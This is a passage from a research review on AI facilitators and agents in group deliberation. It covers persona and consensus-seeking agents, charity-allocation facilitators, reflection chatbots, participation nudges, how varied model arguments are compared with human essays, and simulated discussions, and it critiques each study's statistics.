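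Delegates also reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them about sustainability. This change can't be credited to the tool, because the researchers compared ratings from before the assembly with ratings from after the session, and the delegates had spent the rest of the day in other discussions.

### Personas or common ground

Xia and colleagues gave their personas a firmer basis by drawing them from a survey of Dutch residents. Their trial at Delft University of Technology also compared two aims more directly, because the persona agent and the consensus-seeking agent used the same model, drew evidence from the same documents and posted at the same intervals. Four groups of four students each held two 15-minute discussions, one with each agent. One discussion was about compulsory home insulation and similar improvements, and the other was about offshore wind power.

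Students gave the persona agent an average rating of 5.17 for balancing the arguments in the discussion, compared with 3.98 for the consensus-seeking agent. The averages for reducing pressure to go along with the group were 4.50 and 3.86. The balance rating combines four questions, including whether the AI had brought in new arguments, so it measures what students thought of the AI's contribution rather than whether they raised more arguments themselves.

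The researchers also recorded attitudes before and after each discussion. With the persona agent, fewer students moved further in the direction their group already leaned, and most groups finished with a more moderate average. With the consensus-seeking agent, two of the four groups became more extreme. The clearest case was a group in which three of the four members opposed the policy from the start. A summary of the common ground in such a group will mostly repeat the majority's view, so persuasive arguments theory would predict this result. But students were no more likely to move against their group's leaning with one agent than with the other, so the persona agent seems to have kept students' views in place more than it changed them.

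Xia and colleagues call these findings descriptive because the sample was small, the groups' starting attitudes differed between the two conditions, and they did not formally test the changes in attitude. Even if all four groups had moved the same way, the result would not have been significant on a simple test, because this would happen by chance with a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125 if both directions were equally likely. The study also had no condition without an AI, so it cannot show whether the persona agent restrained polarisation, the consensus-seeking agent encouraged it, or both.

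A larger trial would need to measure the perspectives people express after a persona has spoken. Chakraborty and colleagues propose this as a next step from their own work, using agents that represent underrepresented perspectives.

### Facilitators in the charity groups

Parisi and colleagues ran a much larger test of facilitators that help groups agree. In two studies with 879 people, groups of three discussed how to divide money among three charities. Members then gave their final allocations separately, and the researchers scored how closely these matched on a scale from 0 to 100. Groups that agreed more had more influence over how the researchers divided a real donation of $7,200.

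The first study compared three models given the same simple instructions. The second compared groups that had no facilitator with groups facilitated by one of two versions of Google's Gemini. One version summarised the discussion, while the other looked for common problems, such as agreement without reasons, and asked questions to correct them.

No facilitator significantly increased agreement. There was little room for improvement, since the median group in the first round scored 91 after its discussion. People still preferred having a facilitator. Their most common reason, mentioned 196 times in their comments, was that it included everyone. However, members' shares of the conversation became no more equal, and members talked slightly less.

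ArgumentBot had the opposite effect, leading people to mention more arguments but leaving them feeling less well represented. Group members may feel heard when a bot repeats their points back to them and interrupted when it brings in outside arguments. Neither feeling is a good guide to how many arguments people raise.

#### Shifts in where the money went

Agreement hardly changed, but some of the allocations did. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the questioning facilitator than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summarising facilitator. These changes are substantial, since the three charities received an average of 33% each. Based on the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suggest that the facilitators often repeated a member's unusual proposal, making it a starting point for everyone else.

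If this explanation is right, a facilitator can influence a decision without introducing any arguments, just by repeating one member's view more than another's. Counting distinct arguments would not detect this influence. Brauer and colleagues found that repetition contributes to polarisation, which suggests that the effect could also occur in political discussions.

The statistical evidence for steering is weaker than it looks. The researchers had not planned these comparisons as their main test, and there were 18 of them, covering nine charities and two facilitators. The reported p-values are below 0.001, low enough to remain significant after correction for 18 tests. But after a discussion, the three members of a group tend to choose almost the same allocation. If the test treated members as independent and the correlation within groups was 0.9, the design effect would be 1 + 2 × 0.9 =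 2.8. A p-value of 0.001 would then become about 0.05, which is not convincing across 18 comparisons. Analyzing one average per group would show whether the differences remain significant.

#### When a different aim made little difference

The two facilitators in the second study had quite different jobs. The questioning version intervened most often because members had given no reasons or had agreed too early, a reason it recorded 636 times. Members used words such as "because", "therefore" and "think" about as often with both versions, and they wrote similar amounts. Counting such words is a crude way to measure reasoning, since "I think so" would score as well as a real argument. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that people will give more reasons when an AI is told to draw them out.

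The conditions may have made asking for reasons less useful. Groups had five minutes, their influence over the donation depended on agreeing, and most agreed easily. When everyone is ready to settle, a question about reasons just gets in the way. In the Delft trial, students had fifteen minutes and no reward for agreement, and the two agents seemed to have different effects.

The purpose an AI is given may therefore matter more than its presence, but probably only where people have time and reason to keep arguing. This makes it risky to average results across "AI facilitators" as though they were one treatment. A useful experiment would count the arguments people raise when the same model is told to widen the discussion, to help settle it, or to do neither, with the number and length of its messages held constant. If groups raised fewer arguments when the AI was told to help settle the discussion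 than when it was told to do neither, that would show that seeking agreement narrows the range of arguments.

### Reflection before the discussion

An AI can also avoid interrupting a discussion by only helping people prepare for it. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested this with 1,173 people in 391 groups of three. Before discussing a policy such as police use of live facial recognition, some people spent seven minutes with a chatbot. It asked what they thought, what they knew and what they were only assuming, and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing without AI, and a third set watched an unrelated video.

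The researchers scored the discussions with a version of the Discourse Quality Index, which rates qualities like how well people justify their views and whether they respect counterarguments. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video, and 0.27 higher than those that had reflected in writing. Written reflection alone had no detectable effect.

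The index averages the quality of messages and doesn't count arguments, so a group that carefully justified three arguments could score higher than one that briefly mentioned ten. Google's Gemma 4 was both chatbot and judge, so it may have favoured messages that resembled its own reasoning. The researchers checked its scores against those from another model and from people, which reduces this concern.

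The gain appeared only in groups whose members had disagreed beforehand, where it was 0.38 standard deviations. This makes sense, since considering how an opponent might reason is most useful when an opponent is present. But only 88 groups, about 29 per condition, had no opposing views. With so few groups, the margin of error is about 0.5 standard deviations in either direction, so the chatbot may help like-minded groups too. Those groups are also the most likely to lack arguments, and asking them to imagine the other side might bring some out. Counting the arguments in these transcripts would be a good way to test this.

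Li and colleagues also found that opinions within groups converged during the discussion. The gap between the two most distant members shrank by 0.56 points on a seven-point scale after the chatbot and by 0.37 after the video. Both reductions were statistically significant, but that doesn't show that they differ from each other. If they do, better discussion went with greater convergence in this study, even though no AI took part in the conversation.

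### Nudges that the software skipped at random

Stanford's online discussion platform makes a smaller intervention. When someone in a video discussion hasn't asked to speak for three minutes, it shows them a message encouraging them to contribute. In *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model*, Gelauff, Dindukurthi and colleagues (2024) could measure the effect of these nudges because the software skips some of them at random, so people who were nudged can be compared with similarly quiet people who weren't.

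People requested to speak within 30 seconds after 10.5% of 27,899 nudges, compared with 6.4% of 5,222 skipped nudges. Not everyone who made a request then spoke, and the difference in actual contributions was 3.6 percentage points, or about one extra contribution for every 27 nudges. The first nudge worked best, and by the fourth, people were no more likely to respond than after a skipped one.

The researchers then had GPT-4 rate the contributions from 1 to 5, including for novelty, meaning whether they introduced ideas or perspectives the group hadn't already raised. Contributions after a nudge scored 0.07 higher for novelty than those after a skipped nudge, so they weren't just filler. This rating comes closer to measuring new arguments than most of the outcomes in these studies, although human raters agreed only weakly about novelty.

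Gelauff and colleagues conclude that nudges generate more ideas without lowering quality. That is plausible but goes a little beyond the evidence. Thirty seconds is too short to tell whether a nudge produced a contribution or only made it come sooner. Participants also queue for turns of up to 45 seconds, and the time for each topic is limited, so a quiet person's extra turn may replace someone else's. That would make participation more equal but might not increase the number of ideas. It could still widen the range if quiet people tend to hold different views.

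*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) cites earlier research in which participants rated the platform's discussions about as highly as those with human moderators, including on whether the group had considered opposing arguments. These ratings don't settle the question either, because people can be pleased with a process that hasn't changed in the way they think it has, as the charity groups showed.

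Some of Stanford's nudges are only invitations for a person to speak, some are questions about what an opponent would say, and some are mentions of the listed argument that the group seems to have discussed least. The published comparison combines all three kinds. Researchers could test the last kind separately by checking whether the neglected argument came up more often when the nudge was sent than when it was skipped. The software would only have to record which argument each skipped nudge would have mentioned.

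## Simulations and text studies of how varied AI arguments are

ArgumentBot and Stanford's platform both suggest arguments from lists that people drew up. An AI without a list has to come up with its own, so what it can add to a discussion depends on how varied its arguments are. Researchers have studied this by comparing models' essays with people's, and by having AI agents hold discussions with one another. Models' arguments were generally less varied than people's, especially when researchers didn't ask for variety. These studies show what an AI would say in a discussion but don't test how that would affect what people say next.

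### Essays on the same question

Kim and colleagues used 1,039 human essays from 195 debates in Room for Debate, a *New York Times* feature in which invited writers answered the same question in short essays. They then gave the questions, with no further guidance, to five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and MiniMax.

In samples of up to five essays from the same debate, 65.3% of people's main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. An argument counted as unique if no other writer in the sample made substantially the same one. One debate asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models argued that people should keep up the hygiene that prevents disease but stop pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers argued much the same. Others wrote that ideas of hygiene differ between cultures, or that religious purification rituals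 are a search for the sacred.

In 77% of cases, at least one human writer in the same debate had made substantially the same argument as the model. However, the models repeatedly produced the same few arguments.

The 3.4% figure probably exaggerates the difference. Each model answered each question several times, and the researchers kept one representative main argument per model. This removed any variety among a model's own answers, while every human writer's argument stayed in. If each model made argument A in 60% of its essays and a different rare argument in each of the others, the representative argument would be A for all five models, and none would be unique. But if one essay were picked at random from each model, about 42% of the arguments would be unique on average.

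The human essays are also a high standard for variety. Editors invited the writers, probably to get different views, and five strangers in a chat would repeat one another more than these writers did.

The models may have seen these debates in training, but that doesn't seem to explain the result. Kim and colleagues also studied longer essays from *Boston Review*, including six debates published after the training data for Google's model ended. In those debates, 84.0% of people's main arguments were unique, compared with 35.6% of the models'.

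Supporting arguments are closer than main arguments to the reasons people give in a chat. For 16 debates, the researchers compared essays in which people and models made the same main argument. They found that 41.0% of people's supporting arguments were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. People's supporting arguments were also more concrete. On cybersecurity, for example, one person recommended complex passwords and frequent software updates, while a model wrote that the damage from a breach extends far beyond the company responsible.

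### Asking for variety

Kim and colleagues then asked each model to write as many essays as there were human writers, all at once, with arguments as different as possible. This made the arguments much more varied. The share of unique main arguments within a model's set ranged from 45% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to 82% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 62% for people.

The models' arguments were varied but often differed from the ones people had made. A typical model covered only 50–55% of the distinct main arguments in the human essays, and all five models together covered 73.9%, including 98.1% of the arguments that several people made but only 67.8% of those that just one person made.

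In one debate, about Silicon Valley's influence on Washington, a human writer argued that the industry's lack of demographic diversity gives it blind spots, but none of the five models did. All five models argued that technology workers were needed to fix failing public services, which no human writer had argued.

The models covered half of people's arguments, and other people might not do any better. If 65.3% of arguments are unique in a sample of five writers, four of them would probably cover only about a third of the fifth writer's arguments. The comparison is rough, because the models wrote slightly more essays and may have seen the originals. Still, it suggests that a model asked for variety could supply arguments a small group has missed at least as well as a few extra people could.

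About half of the models' varied arguments matched nothing in the human essays. Some of these could help a discussion and others could distract from it, but Kim and colleagues did not compare the quality of the arguments.

An AI in a chat can read what people have already written, but to find arguments the group has missed, it has to go beyond its first answer, because people are most likely to have already raised the common arguments that models produce by default. Researchers could test whether a model can do this by giving it the saved chats from the ArgumentBot trials, asking it for missing arguments without showing it the list, and having people judge whether its suggestions were new and relevant.

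Using automatic scores to choose among a model's suggestions could also reduce variety. Kim and colleagues tested six automatic evaluators, including reward models, which developers train to predict what text people prefer. All six tended to favour essays with common arguments over essays with rare ones. Among human essays, they favoured the common arguments in 59–75% of debates, depending on the evaluator. A bot that drafts ten suggestions and posts the highest-scoring one would therefore tend to discard unusual arguments.

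### Arguments that models leave out

Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan asked eight models neutral questions on 28 topics, such as whether to abolish capital punishment, and compared the answers with a fixed list of 243 key points, about nine per topic. Each model answered every question five times at each of six lengths.

In answers of up to 100 words, the models averaged between 25% and 33% of the key points, or two or three per topic. Even with a limit of 1,000 words, no model averaged more than 58.4%, or about five per topic. These answers show what someone gets by simply asking the question, not the most a model can produce, because the prompt didn't ask for every argument.

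Much of the difference between models came from how much they wrote. With a limit of 1,000 words, Claude Sonnet 4.5 covered 8.7 percentage points more of the list than Grok 4, but it wrote an average of 881 words, compared with Grok's 280. Among answers of similar length, up to 500 words, the standard deviation in coverage between models was less than three percentage points. Choosing a different model would therefore do little to increase the number of arguments in a short message.

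Short answers also repeated the same points. Each model gave 20 answers per question at the four shortest limits, from 50 to 200 words. Between 13% and 22% of key points appeared in most of a model's answers at each of these limits, and between 26% and 35% never appeared.

A second model would fill the gaps only if it raised arguments that the first omitted, and we can't tell from similar totals whether the models omit the same ones. If each model omitted 30% of the key points independently of the others, two models would both omit only 9%, and all eight would omit almost none. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan have released the data needed to check this by counting the key points that no model mentioned.

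The models' shared political lean suggests that their omissions overlap. The researchers classified the sides of most topics on a libertarian-authoritarian scale, a left-right scale, or both. All eight models were more likely to keep libertarian and left-wing arguments in short answers, and they gave those arguments more space in longer ones. For Grok 4, though, the leftward lean was only slightly larger than the imbalance in the list itself. On topics with a libertarian and an authoritarian side, the first argument was libertarian in 62.5% of responses on average.

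The arguments the models favoured might be better ones, but the lean still matters for a bot that comes up with its own suggestions. ArgumentBot was supposed to pick at random among the missing arguments, so any lean came mainly from the list and from what the group had already said. A model that chose the arguments itself might keep supplying ones from the same side in group after group. According to persuasive arguments theory, this would move groups towards that side. A group that already leaned that way could end up with more distinct arguments but a more lopsided discussion.

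### Simulated Reddit threads

Unlike models writing separate essays, agents in a discussion can read the points already made and raise different ones. Chakraborty and colleagues tested this by having AI agents continue 120 real Reddit threads on technology, gaming, relationships and entertainment.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote all the comments. In each of 15 rounds, one agent read the thread and replied to the original post or a comment of its choice. As in the Thanksgiving experiment, the agents were generic in some threads and had personas in others. Each of the 68 personas came with sample comments by real users.

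The researchers also collected threads from Moltbook, a social network where AI agents write all the posts and comments. The table shows the average semantic similarity of the first 15 comments by each kind of author. A lower score suggests a wider range of ideas.

| Who wrote the comments | Average similarity | Words per comment |
|---|---|---|
| People on Reddit | 0.225 | 34 |
| Generic agents | 0.541 | 79 |
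| Persona agents | 0.458 | 36 |
| Persona agents, with some groups over-represented | 0.459 | 37 |
| Agents on Moltbook | 0.321 | 68 |

Giving agents personas closed about a quarter of the gap between generic agents and people. Some of that improvement may come from shorter comments, since personas more than halved their length, and long comments that restate the subject are likely to resemble one another. But people and persona agents wrote comments of about the same length, so length doesn't explain the remaining gap. Part of that gap could come from people's jokes and digressions, which lower similarity without adding arguments.

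#### Changing who speaks

Accounts that the researchers identified as female had written only 3–4% of the real comments on technology and gaming, so in a further test they chose female personas for 80% of turns in those threads. They also chose personas over 35 for 80% of turns in the entertainment threads, and made 80% of the personas in the relationship threads introverts. Average similarity barely changed.

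This result is not very surprising, because half of the original personas were already female and raising their share to 80% made the mix of speakers less even. A better test of whether representation broadens a discussion would start with personas in the same proportions as real users, with women writing 3% of technology comments, and then raise that share to half.

The agents' topics did change, most clearly in the technology threads, where 53.3% of topics had no close match in either the human threads or the ordinary persona threads. The equivalent figure for the ordinary persona threads was 43.8%. Agents paid more attention to usability, unnoticed maintenance work, job loss and caregiving. Average similarity can't detect this kind of change, because two discussions can be equally varied while covering different subjects.

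The change also doesn't show what women would say if more of them joined these threads. GPT-5.2 may have relied on stereotypes about what women care about, even though the researchers gave it real comments to imitate. To check, researchers could compare the new topics with what women write in technology forums where they make up a larger share of users.

#### Mixing models

Comments on Moltbook were more varied than those of the persona agents but less varied than people's. The agents there run on several models, so mixing models may broaden a discussion. But they also discussed different subjects from the Reddit threads, and often turned general topics to AI identity or meaning. A fairer test would use the same Reddit threads and personas, but with several models writing the comments.

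### Agents in a simulated citizens' assembly

Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, compared groups of five AI agents with 407 people from twelve citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public discussed policy questions on topics including climate and healthcare. Before and after a two-round discussion, each agent answered the survey the people had answered, rating statements about the issue and ranking possible policies.

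Flechtner measured the spread of views by the average distance between two members' answers. Before the discussion, it was 18.8 for people and about 6.5 for agents. Most of this difference may come from how the agent groups were set up. In most of them, all five agents ran on the same model with the same instructions, at a setting that makes a model choose its most likely answer each time, so their answers should be nearly identical.

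Groups that combined models from different companies are a better test. Their starting spread was about 9.5, still only half that of people.

During the discussion, the spread of people's answers fell from 18.8 to 17.6, while the spread of agents' answers rose slightly. Flechtner sees this as a reversal of how people deliberate. But the agents started out almost identical, so they had little room to converge, and almost any change would have pushed them apart.

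In a smaller pilot of 60 discussions, Flechtner gave the agents personas built from real assembly members' survey answers. This raised the starting spread to 27.7, well above that of people. One reason is that Flechtner sorted the members of each assembly into five clusters by their views and gave each cluster one agent, whatever its size. In an assembly on energy, a cluster with 14 of the 29 people got the same number of agents as a cluster with only one person. The persona descriptions also focused on the five statements on which a cluster differed most from the average, which probably exaggerated its views.

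Giving AI agents personas can make them disagree, but their disagreement may not resemble the public's. An AI that speaks for absent people could therefore make a very rare view seem common.

The survey records which statements agents endorse but not which arguments they voice, and two agents with identical answers could still give different reasons. Flechtner reports that agents in the transcripts rarely defended incompatible positions and mostly developed different parts of a shared one. Such a discussion could contain many distinct arguments but few objections.

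A measure of discussion quality does not necessarily show how varied the arguments are. On a four-point scale that covers qualities such as justification and respect, the language model agents averaged 2.94, compared with 2.98 for people in a separate deliberation.

### When uniform AI text could narrow human discussion

A group gains whenever it takes up an argument it would otherwise have missed, even if an AI suggests the same few arguments to every group and so makes their discussions more alike. Suppose two groups each voice 12 arguments, six of which come up in both. An AI then suggests the same two new arguments to each group, and the members take up both without dropping any of their own. Each group now voices 14 arguments, and the two groups together voice 20 instead of 18. The share that comes up in both groups rises from 6 of 18 (33%) to 8 of 20 (40%).

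An AI can also prompt people to make points it might not make itself. In simulations, Chakraborty and colleagues found that AI comments were much less varied than people's, but in their Thanksgiving experiment, people's own posts were more varied in threads with AI agents.

The danger is greater when there are many agents. Suppose each agent makes three arguments, chosen at random from the same stock of six. Five agents will make 15 statements but supply only about 5.8 distinct arguments on average, or 6 × (1 − 0.5⁵). With a stock of 30, they would supply about 12.3, or 30 × (1 − 0.9⁵). If the stock is small, extra agents mostly add repetition, which may discourage people who disagree from speaking.

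Using models from different companies would help, but perhaps not much. In Kim and colleagues' debates, models from five companies produced nearly the same main arguments when nobody asked for variety. Asking each agent for different arguments, or telling it which ones the others have already made, may help more.

A single model that serves thousands of groups could also make arguments less varied across groups without narrowing the discussion in any one of them. For example, each group might gain two common arguments and lose one unusual argument that a member had no time to make. Each group would then raise one more argument than before, but unusual arguments would become rarer across all the groups. Researchers could detect this by counting the distinct arguments across all the groups with the AI and across an equal number without it. They would need to sort the comments without a predefined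 list of arguments, because such a list would probably omit the rarest ones.

The effect also depends on how much people adopt what the AI writes. Its lack of variety matters little if they ignore it, but if they post its text as their own, as people often did in Huq and colleagues' chat rooms, their discussion can become as uniform as the AI's writing. If most members of a group did this with the same model, the studies of AI-written essays would be a much better guide to the range of arguments the group raises.

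### What simulated groups can't show

People in group discussions leave some arguments unsaid because they fear disapproval, forget what they know or run out of time. AI agents don't have these problems unless researchers build them into the simulation. An agent told to keep quiet when outnumbered may do so, but this shows only that it follows instructions. A simulation therefore can't establish whether a bot would help a reluctant person speak, or whether reading the bot's messages would leave people less time for their own arguments.

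Simulated members may also accept behaviour that would annoy real people. In *Scalable Evaluation of Online Facilitation Strategies via Synthetic Simulation of Discussions*, Tsirmpas, Androutsopoulos and Pavlopoulos (2025) had LLMs play both the users and the facilitators of online discussions, and instructed some of the users to troll. Comments were less toxic with a facilitator, but the facilitators intervened at almost every opportunity, despite instructions to do so only when necessary. The simulated users tolerated this, whereas such interventions usually irritate people.

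Testing a bot only on simulated users could therefore miss a problem like the one in the second ArgumentBot trial, where people felt they had less opportunity to contribute. Tsirmpas and colleagues recommend using simulations to find faults in facilitators before testing them with people, but stress that human studies are still necessary.

Simulated discussions also tend to be too friendly. In Chakraborty and colleagues' study, human Reddit comments averaged 0.108 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, while AI comments averaged about 0.03. Agents that joined after reading 25 human comments were only slightly more toxic than those that had read none. A simulation like this would underestimate how often hostility drives people out of a discussion before they make arguments they might otherwise have made.

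Simulations are more useful for checking the AI's own messages. Developers can run a bot through hundreds of simulated or saved discussions to see whether it repeats itself, suggests arguments the group has already made or favours one side. Researchers could test whether simulations can also predict how people respond by recreating the ArgumentBot trials with simulated members. To match the real groups, the simulated groups would need to raise more arguments with a moderator than without one, but rate their opportunity to contribute lower.
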